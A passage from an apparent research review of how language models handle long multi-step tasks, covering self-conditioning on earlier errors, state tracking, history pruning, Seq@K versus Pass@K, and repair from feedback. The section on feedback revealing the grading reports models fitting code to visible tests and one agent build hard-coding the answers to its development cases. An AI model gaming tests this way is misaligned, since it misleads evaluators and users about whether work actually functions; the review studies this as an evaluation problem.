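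Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and counted those in which an agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in 48% of the failures in the household simulator ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment, because nobody gave the same agents a clean history for comparison, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the step is too hard for it. Sinha and colleagues also note that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

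### Whether thinking removes the effect

With their thinking mode on, Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning in the running sum. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may have weakened its tendency to continue patterns. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the model's thinking from earlier turns, so it starts each turn afresh. In the thinking they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. It is unclear how this fits with the grading, which would penalize a model for ignoring a wrong total and adding up the values again.

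Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, as they still self-conditioned. When asked to check their previous total before each answer, they improved at first, but the checks filled their context window and their accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without checking. Qwen3 thinking models given the same instruction hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

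Later work shows that thinking does not protect models from every kind of mistake in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with one or two wrong draft solutions, and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem. On a set of 132 science questions, Qwen3-32B was right 57.6% of the time without a draft, 34.2% with one wrong draft and 23.3% with two. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less with one wrong draft, from 91.1% to 84.8% on 21 competition math problems and hardly at all on another set of ten. Explicitly warning the models that the draft was wrong did not restore accuracy for most of them.

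Qwen3-32B therefore resisted wrong totals but not wrong drafts. The drafts probably do more harm because they contain an argument about the problem the model has to solve, while a wrong total is only a number it can ignore. In the Game of 24, a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues found that new solutions resembled the structure of the wrong draft. Most of the drafts came from other models, so this is not strictly self-conditioning. But an agent's record of a failed plan is more like a draft than a list of totals, so the stable results on the running sum may overstate how reliable models are in long agent runs.

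### The running sum in a single turn

Thinking had another large effect on the running sum. To score the same task in one pass, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the most words they could add up correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Without thinking, majority voting among several answers gave only a small improvement when it used the same total number of tokens as written reasoning.

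These results are from 2025, and newer models may get much further, but small differences in reliability still add up. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long command-line tasks into segments. Among runs that reached a segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, the gap widened as the rates fell to 47% and 16%.

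The running sum is also easier to compress than most long tasks, because a model can add the values in any order or in groups, which it cannot do with moves in a puzzle. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, where the order matters. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but did substantially better with it.

### Supplying the true state

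Chess shows how hard it can be to track a state from moves alone. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the resulting position. To measure how much errors mattered, they played random sequences of four legal moves from GPT-4o's position and checked whether they were also legal on the real board. About 60% of the sequences were legal after the shortest games, but only about 1.5% after the longest. Legal next moves remained common, however, so a model can often continue a game plausibly even when the position it reports is badly wrong.

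Showing a model the board should help it play better. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o4-mini scored 73.3% against an opponent that moves at random, and 83.3% when it was always shown the board. Grok 3 Mini's score rose from 61.7% to 66.7% with the same change. Each score comes from only 30 games, so the gains are worth about three games and one and a half games, and both could be luck.

LUMINA, published in January 2026, tests the effect of the state more directly. Rakhsha and colleagues used three small worlds in which a program can always supply the true state and the best next actions. ListWorld is the list game described earlier. In TreeWorld, the model searches a branching tree for a hidden value by asking for the children of one node at a time. GridWorld is a square grid with holes, where the model has to reach a target within a limited budget.

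An oracle, a source of help that is always right, can supply the current state, the next subtask or both. When it supplies the state, it can also delete the earlier history. These options give six conditions, including one without help. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their thinking mode was off, but they wrote some reasoning before each action.

State information helped most in TreeWorld, where efficient search requires a model to remember which nodes it has found and which of those it has yet to open. It made little difference in GridWorld, probably because a position on a grid is easy to work out from the moves, though knowing the next subtask did help there. The value of an externally updated state therefore depends on how hard the state is to track.

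The benefit of help also depends on the model. Larger models fail less often, so help can improve their results less. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore gave larger models harder tasks, so that all sizes started with similar success rates, about 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. With starting rates matched, larger models gained more than smaller ones from state information, while help with planning was about equally useful at every size.

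The step accuracy of over 60% is consistent with almost no run succeeding in the same settings. A model with 60% accuracy at each step would complete ten steps without an error only 0.6% of the time.

### The current board or the list of moves

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, compared giving models the current state with giving them the history in Sudoku, Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares), and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with "greater than" signs between some cells). They trained separate copies of two small models on three kinds of input: the starting board and all the moves since, the current board alone, or every board and move so far. The models had to answer with only the next move.

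The table shows the average success rate on puzzles as hard as those in training. Yuan and Xie trained one group of models mainly by reinforcement learning, after a short introduction to the task, and trained another group only to imitate worked examples.

| Model and puzzle | Reinforcement learning: moves | Reinforcement learning: current board | Reinforcement learning: all boards and moves | Imitation: moves | Imitation: current board | Imitation: all boards and moves |
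|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5% | 97.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3% | 76.1% | 57.4% | 2.2% | 56.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1% | 75.0% | 44.4% | 57.9% | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0% | 89.7% | 43.6% | 5.3% | 52.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4% | 36.6% | 50.3% |

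In every row of the table, under both kinds of training, models given the current board did better than models given only the moves. The advantage was most consistent in Sokoban, where each move changes the player's position and sometimes a box's. It was less consistent in Sudoku and Futoshiki, where digits never move. This pattern supports the earlier explanation of why an updated board helped so little in *Sudoku-Bench*.

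Some of the largest gaps, however, come from training rather than an inability to use the moves. Given only a list of moves, Qwen3-4B solved 0.1% of the Futoshiki puzzles after reinforcement learning but 57.9% after imitation, so it could evidently learn to play from that list.

Adding the full history to the current board made every result worse after reinforcement learning. Yuan and Xie explain that the extra history is redundant and can lead a model to learn accidental patterns. After imitation, the effect was mixed, and Qwen2.5-3B did considerably better with the history in Sudoku and Futoshiki. Longer input is therefore not always harmful, even when a perfect player wouldn't need the added information.

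Yuan and Xie then removed part of the input to Qwen3-4B models that had been trained on all boards and moves. Without the current board, success fell almost to zero on all three puzzles. With only the current board, it fell from 89.1% to 39.2% in Sudoku and from 44.2% to 26.6% in Futoshiki, which suggests that these models relied mainly on the board. In Sokoban it fell from 58.2% to 3.1%, so the history mattered there too. The unfamiliar format may also explain part of each drop.

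All these models learned one puzzle with one kind of input and could not reason before moving. An ordinary model given the same inputs in a prompt, with its thinking mode on, might well behave differently.

### How much history to keep

In the running-sum task, the simplest way to reduce self-conditioning was to shorten the history the model saw. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, and the model stayed accurate for longer as they kept fewer turns. This works because each step requires only the last total and the next word. Removing earlier turns does not correct a total that is already wrong.

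Old information can also be harmful even if it was correct at the time. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), agents filling in expense forms in a business program did better with only their last five tool calls than with the full history. The suggested reason is that older calls show values that the form no longer contains. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing the model's earlier replies often made little difference in ordinary conversations. In mathematics problems spread over several turns, removing them recovered some of the lost performance.

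The effect of pruning the history in LUMINA varied by model and world. Averaged over the three worlds, pruning helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. In ListWorld, however, it helped Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of every size, and only GPT-4o showed signs of harm. The larger Qwen3 models' losses must therefore come from the other worlds. Pruning made results worse in GridWorld, where Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that it is useful to know where one has come from.

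A perfect player would not need that information, but an imperfect one can use it to avoid walking back and forth. Pruning also deletes the model's reasoning from earlier steps, including any plan it had made. This may hurt large models more, because their plans are more likely to be good. A protocol can easily restore a little of the history. In their move-by-move test of the 8-puzzle, Schepanowski and Ling showed the model its previous move to keep it from immediately undoing that move, though this does not prevent longer loops.

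Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that shortening the history hurt performance on three tasks with a changing state: keeping several account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and editing a short string. Nine models received the same operations either one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a state carried forward, or all in a single prompt.

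Taking one operation per turn with the full history gave the highest success rate at every length. Each doubling of the number of operations reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one. With a single prompt, success started lower but fell about as fast as with the full history.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because shortening the history also removed earlier work that the models may have needed. Mittal also reports that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This resembles self-conditioning, but accuracy would fall even with a constant rate of new errors if one wrong balance makes later answers wrong. The models were mostly old or small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

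The results are consistent with the idea that pruning helps when what remains is correct and sufficient for the next decision, and the model can use it well. A last total meets this condition, but a few recent turns of a tree search do not. Pruning also shortens the input. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), the full history on BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms, grew by 48.5 tokens per step and reached 27,500 tokens per call, compared with about 250 for a compact state.

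### When the model has the right state and still errs

Updating the state outside the model keeps the model's tracking errors from carrying over from one turn to the next. The model still has to use the state to decide what to do, and it can fail at this even in a very simple task.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked small models to archive log files without touching any that were locked. Occasionally, a background job locked an unlocked file or unlocked a locked one, and announced which file had changed but not its new state. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the model could always work out which files were locked. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, at most 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with 22.8% without reasoning.

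Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 decision points and gave the model an accurate table of every lock just before it answered. The table reduced the share of attempts on locked files from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning, used in place of the table, reduced it to 6%. With the table, the model also made 101 attempts instead of 43, so the number on locked files rose from 21 to 32. The table helped the newer Qwen3.5-9B more, cutting the share from 40% to 16%, but the model's own reasoning cut it to 4%. Both models often tried to move a file that the table listed as locked. Keeping track of the state and acting on it are evidently separate abilities, at least for small models that answer without reasoning.

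Outdated notes in the history caused further errors. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 10 of these cases when the notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept. Reasoning reduced the 31 to 21. In longer runs of 16 turns, however, keeping the model's full earlier reasoning lowered the rate of attempts on locked files from 4.6% to 1.7%. This is consistent with the idea that pruning the history can hurt by deleting useful reasoning.

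The model may also need to see the correct state at every turn for it to outweigh the history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a counter that rose by one at each step. After the first error, a single correction message often failed to fix the counter because the model continued from the numbers in its own earlier lines. A move-by-move environment has an advantage because it gives the correct state again after every move.

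A model that is shown the current state still has to plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the model can see that disk 2 is on peg B, but it must work out which move to make next. Su and colleagues showed their models the board after every move, and the models still got stuck in loops. In LUMINA, help with planning benefited models of every size.

It is less clear how much past mistakes harm a model that can see the true state. Sinha and colleagues measured self-conditioning in a task where nobody corrected the total, so their result does not settle the question for interactive evaluations that correct the state. The Tower of Hanoi would allow a direct test, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. A researcher could show a model the same board with no history, with a short, efficient history, or with an equally long history full of pointless moves, and compare its next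 move. If the model played worse after the pointless moves than after the efficient ones, the history would be hurting its play even though it could see the board. If it played equally badly in all three cases, the more likely problem would be planning.

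## Experiments that change what the model is told about its errors

The experiments above varied the state and history given to the model. An environment can also supply error feedback, and the effect of that feedback is easiest to measure when the environment supplies nothing else. In most of the tests below, a model submits a complete answer, receives some information about its errors, and submits another answer. The feedback covers the whole attempt instead of a single step. There is no position to update, and the number of steps before the first error does not affect the score.

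### Seq@K and Pass@K

Yen and colleagues introduced Seq@K in October 2026 as a counterpart to Pass@K, in which the attempts are independent. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, x is the prompt for one of them, and Y_1 to Y_K are a model's attempts at it. V(Y) is 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Both metrics take the best result among the K attempts and average it over the tasks:

Pass@K = (1/N) Σ E[max(V(Y_1), ..., V(Y_K))], with each Y_t drawn from π(· | x)

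Seq@K = (1/N) Σ E[max(V(Y_1), ..., V(Y_K))], with each Y_t drawn from π(· | x, H_t)

Σ sums over the tasks, E is the expected value, and π is the model's probability distribution over answers. The history H_t contains all attempts before attempt t and the feedback on each. The two formulas differ only in H_t. When K is 1, H_t is empty and both formulas reduce to one-pass scoring.

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, Pass@K for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^K, the formula for independent retries given earlier. Researchers usually run n attempts, count the c that pass, and estimate Pass@K as 1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. With two passes in ten attempts, the estimated Pass@5 is 78%. These formulas don't apply to Seq@K because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

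A Seq@K run stops at the first attempt that passes, so the score cannot fall as K grows, regardless of the feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found that all seven models tested on two sets of programming problems improved when they could repair their code over up to five attempts. But five independent attempts would also have improved their scores, so the useful comparison is between Seq@K and Pass@K at the same K.

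Yen and colleagues give the model three kinds of feedback. The first is only a verdict that its attempt failed. The second is the raw results, which are either the failed tests or the grader's decision on each item of a rubric (a list of requirements for the answer). The third is a critique written by the model under test or another language model, with or without access to the rubric.

Refine@K, an earlier metric, works much like Seq@K. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *ICPC-Eval* for 118 problems from university programming contests. Refine@K gives the model only its latest program and the feedback on it, while Seq@K by default keeps every earlier attempt. If the program fails one of the sample tests printed with the problem, the feedback includes the expected and actual outputs. If it fails a hidden test, the feedback includes only the type of error, such as a wrong answer or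 a program that ran too long.

### How feedback changes the ranking

Yen and colleagues ran 16 models on seven benchmarks, with at most ten models on each, and most comparisons used 30 to 45 tasks. AdvancedIF tests whether a model can follow complicated instructions. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, and ResearchRubrics consists of research assignments. DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, and RSA, which tests applying a system of rules, are both parts of CL-bench. MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro are programming benchmarks in which the solution to an easier problem helps with a harder one.

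The table shows the programming results for up to five attempts.

| Model | MBPP Pro: independent attempts | MBPP Pro: bare verdict | MBPP Pro: failed tests shown | HumanEval Pro: independent attempts | HumanEval Pro: bare verdict | HumanEval Pro: failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
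| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

With independent attempts on HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst of the four models was 10.8 percentage points. When the models saw the failed tests, the gap grew to 51.7 points, and Gemini 3 Flash went from last place to second. The 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from 12.5 to 52.5 points, so the increase is fairly certain even with only 40 tasks. The gap also grew on MBPP Pro, but that increase could be due to chance.

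On AdvancedIF, feedback had the opposite effect. The gap shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place, with 50% of the tasks solved, to a four-way tie for first, with 100%. (Sonnet 4.6 was also the default grader on this benchmark, though it graded under both procedures.) All seven models solved at least 93% of the tasks once they had the grader's decision on every requirement, which left almost no room for differences. The models may still differ in how well they use feedback, and harder tasks might have separated them.

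Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, excluding the programming tasks, Pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68. Much of that correlation comes from the first attempt, which happens under nearly the same conditions in both procedures. Yen and colleagues therefore subtracted the first-attempt score from each and compared only the gains from attempts two to five. The correlation between these gains was −0.08.

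This figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.31 that allows for a moderate relationship in either direction. Independent retries added nothing in 11 of the 26 pairs, so the gain from retries varied little. On AdvancedIF, where nearly every model finished close to 100%, the gain from feedback mostly reflects how many tasks the model failed at first. The result is good evidence that the gain from retries is a poor predictor of the gain from feedback, but weaker evidence that the two depend on unrelated abilities.

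Yen and colleagues simulated choosing one of the four programming models by its score on ten tasks, then measured how well the chosen model solved other tasks with feedback. On HumanEval Pro, the model with the best Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new tasks on average. Choosing at random would have given 72.5%, the mean of the four scores, so Pass@5 was no help. The model with the best Seq@3 solved 96.8%, and the Seq@3 test cost about a fifth less to run because the runs tended to succeed and stop sooner. On MBPP Pro the advantage was smaller, with 98.4% for the model chosen by Seq@3 and 90.2% for the one chosen by Pass@5.

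The ranking can also depend on the number of attempts. On DKR, Gemini 3 Flash had solved 23.3% of the tasks after its first retry, and Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 16.7%. After five attempts, Gemini had solved 26.7% and Opus 50.0%. This is only an illustration, because the first-retry scores differ by two tasks out of 30 and the two models had different critics. The timing of a model's improvement can also vary with the setup. Qwen3.6 Max made 20% of its total gain on the first retry under one setup and at least half of it under two others.

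### How informative the feedback has to be

On DKR, Yen and colleagues compared kinds of feedback by taking the requirements that a model's first attempt failed and measuring the share that its best attempt met. With independent retries, five models met 36.5% of these requirements, simply because a new answer sometimes meets a requirement that the last one missed. With only a verdict, they met 34.4%, and with a critique from a model that had not seen the rubric, they met 36.8%. When the critic had seen the rubric, they met 73.8%.

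On these tasks, telling the models that an answer had failed did not help them, and neither did a plausible critique from a reader who did not know the grading criteria. The models could evidently make most of the corrections but could not work out which ones were needed.

A verdict without an explanation helps more in programming, at least for some models. Compared with independent attempts, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 17 points on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro, but changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its code failed. A programming task also has fewer hidden expectations than a rubric with a dozen items, so a capable model that knows its first interpretation of the task was wrong has a fair chance of finding the right one.

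Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, separated the effect of telling a model the requirements from the effect of telling it which ones its answer had failed to meet. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer counted as correct only if it met all of them. The models then had up to five turns to improve their answers.

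Without any feedback, the models hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and many models got slightly worse. When each turn listed the checklist items that the last answer had failed, Gemini reached 94.7%. When it got the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%. About 70% of the benefit of the detailed feedback therefore came from learning the grading criteria. Llama 3.1 70B went from 4.6% to 48.2% with the whole checklist and to 69.7% with the failed items, so the share was about two thirds.

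Lee and colleagues also gave the models feedback on only half of the checklist items. The models corrected those items but made little progress on the others. Detailed feedback does not seem to prompt a more careful review of the whole answer.

Detailed feedback also changed the rankings. GPT-5 had the second-best first answers of the 34 models, but after four rounds of feedback it scored 79.0%, the lowest of the 11 proprietary reasoning models. The experiment limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens per answer, which may have hurt GPT-5 more than the others. OpenAI's much smaller o3-mini rose from 19.5% to 98.2%.

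Feedback can do harm because it usually comes with the failed attempt. Xu and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solved more contest problems with feedback than with the same number of independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which do not write long reasoning, independent attempts worked better. This is consistent with findings by Sinha and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues that errors in the context lead to more errors.

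### How revisions fail

In the programming tasks, Yen and colleagues found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An identical program fails the same tests again, so Qwen3 Coder Flash in effect had about half as many retries as the other models.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes the same behavior over longer runs. It followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten attempts to repair Python and Java programs. Of the programs that the models never repaired, between 38% and 49% stayed the same through all ten attempts. The first attempt produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed.

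The study also found that a failed program was 36 times as likely to be repaired if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the task had passed. Repair thus worked mostly on tasks that the model could already solve some of the time, many of which Pass@K would have counted as solved anyway. Feedback helped much more on DKR, where no model solved more than 13.3% of the tasks in five independent attempts, but models given critiques solved between 26.7% and 50.0%. The likely reason is that a critic who has seen the rubric supplies information that the model could not have found by trying again.

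Other revisions change the answer without correcting the error described in the feedback. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline questions on other subjects, and a user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question, and the feedback was that it should have declined. In each revision it kept arguing about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. It failed the same requirement five times. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

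A model can also identify a problem and still not fix it. In one programming task, the tests called a function that the prompt did not name, and the feedback showed the name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash wrote in its fourth attempt that the names did not match, but attributed this to a copying mistake in the problem and kept the wrong name. Mouseli and Moayedi's models similarly tried to move files that an accurate table listed as locked.

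The third way to fail is to fix one error and introduce another. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast script under 18 requirements. Its first four attempts failed four, three, two and one of them, respectively. The fifth met that last requirement but broke one that the previous two attempts had met, by rewriting passages it should have referred to someone else. Seq@K counts this run as a complete failure, although the last answer was much better than the first.

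To estimate how common these patterns are, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. It labeled 22% as addressing none of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 44% as addressing all. Revisions that addressed none of the feedback almost never passed. Many that addressed all of it also failed, especially on AdvancedIF and DKR, where an answer has to meet many requirements at once. A second model, Claude Sonnet, agreed with 80% of the labels in a sample, but with a smaller share on DKR. No human checked the labels on this scale, so the percentages are approximate.

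A model is at greater risk of breaking a correct answer when it gets no outside feedback. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in C++ programs without running tests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small edit at a time, it broke a correct program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one 6% of the time. At those rates, about 17% of the programs would be correct in the long run. The damage was usually much smaller when the model rewrote the whole file. In some runs, the model added and removed the same change indefinitely, much like the loops in the Tower of Hanoi.

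Seq@K cannot detect this weakness because the run ends as soon as an answer passes. That is realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests. But a user who cannot tell when an answer is right may ask the model to revise a correct one, and Seq@K does not measure what happens then.

### How much of the earlier attempts to keep

Keeping every attempt and its feedback makes the prompt longer at each turn. Yen and colleagues tested a shorter prompt that replaced the earlier attempts with a summary. Success rates fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchRubrics and 6.1 on DKR, but hardly changed on AdvancedIF, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro.

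One plausible reason is that a summary loses details that matter when an answer has to satisfy a long rubric. Earlier feedback describes requirements that the next answer must still meet, and the exact wording of an earlier answer shows how the model met them. In programming, the latest program and the latest failed test contain most of what the model needs. AdvancedIF fits this explanation less well because its answers also have to meet several requirements. However, its raw results list the decision on every requirement at each turn.

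*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* compared giving the model the full history with giving it only the latest critique. The full history did not increase the share of programs repaired, and on APPS-Comp, a set of competition problems, it lowered success by 7.5 points. Of the programs left unrepaired, 49% never changed with the full history, compared with 38% without it.

### Repair within a chain of tasks

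The experiments described so far give a model several attempts at one problem, but in practice a repaired answer often becomes the basis for further work. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on chains of Python tasks in which each task extends or reorganizes the code from the previous ones. Unit tests (short automatic checks) run after every task. If the code fails, the model gets one chance to correct it.

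This applies the earlier calculations' rule of one retry per step, but each step is a whole programming task. Schweim and Ahmad measured how far each model got along the chain and how often its corrections worked, and found that the two were only partly correlated. GPT-5 was best at both. Some smaller models got only moderately far, but their corrections often worked.

However, each model's recovery rate is measured on its own failures. A weaker model fails on easier tasks, where the mistake may be simple to fix, while a stronger model fails mainly on hard ones. A small model with a high recovery rate is therefore not necessarily better at repair. Giving every model the same faulty code to correct would make the comparison fair.

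Scoring a chain also requires deciding how to treat damage that a later step repairs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) scores chains of 20 coding requests in two ways. The main score is the share of runs whose code passes every hidden test after the last request. The stricter score counts only those runs in which the code also passed each request's own tests at the time and never broke a test it had already passed. The difference between the two is the share of runs that failed a test along the way but passed every test at the end.

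### When detailed feedback gives away the grading

One objection to all these results is that detailed feedback reveals what the grader checks. In the programming tasks of Yen and colleagues, the feedback showed up to two failed tests at a time, with the expected output of each, and the next attempt was graded on the same tests. Over four rounds, a model could see up to eight tests and write a program that returned the right answers only for those eight. The prompt included an instruction not to do this, but models could ignore it.

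The feedback can also make up for a badly written task. In 15 of the original 100 programming tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named, so a model could pass only by guessing the name or learning it from the feedback. Yen and colleagues left these tasks out of their main comparisons, but note that other defects may remain. On HumanEval Pro, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 25.0% to 89.2% with the feedback, but reached only 33.3% when told only whether its code had passed. Some of the rise to 89.2% could come from learning what an ambiguous problem meant.

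Code repaired to pass visible tests can still fail hidden ones. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired code for real software issues, using tests that a model had written from the issue descriptions. After repair, 22 more patches passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the developers' hidden tests. When Claude was told only whether the visible tests had passed, repair led 14 more patches to pass them, and 8 of those failed the hidden tests. Withholding the details does not solve the problem, since a model can also fit its code to a pass-or-fail result.

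The gap can be much wider when there are few visible cases. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents and could check them on a small set of development cases. Eleven of the builds scored at least 90 on those cases but averaged 9.9 on new ones. The code of one build contained the answers to its two development cases. Programs can also fail hidden tests without such a shortcut, because feedback cannot correct an error that no visible test detects. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 5.6% to 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones.

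Whether detailed feedback invalidates a score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A Seq@K score with detailed feedback doesn't measure what a model can do unaided, and it should not be compared with a one-pass score as if it did. If a question has a single correct answer and the feedback contains it, the score is worthless because the model only has to copy the answer. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) deals with this by masking any part of the feedback that reveals the correct answer. To support a claim that the code works in general, the tests that grade it have to differ from the tests the model saw.

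In other cases, the supposed leak is a normal part of the job. A client who rejects a draft usually explains what is missing, and a good assistant then supplies it. The rubric in DKR provides similar feedback, though it is more thorough than most clients. In test-driven development, programmers write the tests first and show them to whoever writes the code. Ahmed and colleagues imitated this by showing the developers' tests to the models. Of the patches that then passed, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else in the software, so a separate check was still useful.

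The feedback in a test should therefore match what the model will get in use. Xu and colleagues follow the rules of a programming contest, which reveal the type of error but not the hidden test. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) had agents write the same five programs, which control devices such as a water tank, with four levels of help. At the first level, the agents had one attempt and no feedback. At the second, they wrote and ran their own tests. At the third, they received a pass-or-fail signal from the hidden tests, and at the fourth, a detailed report from those tests. The researchers treat the second level as the main one because it is closest to how an engineer works from a written specification.

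A benchmark can also use some of its criteria for feedback and reserve the rest for the final grade. The half-checklist results of Lee and colleagues suggest that scores would then be far lower than the 90% or more that many models reach with full feedback. The check in Pencil Puzzle Bench largely avoids revealing grading criteria through feedback, because it reports only violations of rules that the model already knows.

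## Observations of agents in longer tasks: recovery, exploration and rule-breaking

A program could usually check every answer in the puzzles and programming tasks above, but there is seldom such a checker for agents that handle a complaint or search the web over many turns. To find out whether these agents also leave mistakes unrepaired or settle too soon on one idea, researchers have to judge each step from the record of a run or build a simpler task that a program can score. Agents can also break rules in ways that a model writing a single answer cannot, because they can act on files, tools and sometimes the grader.

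### How often agents correct their mistakes

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B corrected its own errors on two sets of tool-use tasks, BFCL-v3 and τ²-bench. BFCL-v3 tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs over a conversation. In τ²-bench, the model works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company and must follow the company's rules while another model plays the customer.

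OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged the runs. It listed every step with a clear error and decided whether the agent later corrected the error. A step counted as an error only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, so a reasonable attempt that failed did not count. A correction counted only if the record confirmed that the error or its effects were gone. The rates are averages of three evaluations.

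| Benchmark | Runs with at least one error | Steps with an error | Errors later corrected | Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 | 79.4% | 16.3% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| τ²-bench | 96.0% | 28.7% | 17.5% | 3.4% |

The agent corrected fewer than one error in five. This is far below the recovery rates of about 70% to 88% in *SkillHorizon*, but that study used other models and counted failed goals instead of single steps. Corrections can be simple. In one of Li and Cai's examples, an agent requested the dollar value of 20,000 yuan and, in the same step, set a budget limit of $20,000. It then corrected the limit to $2,857.14.

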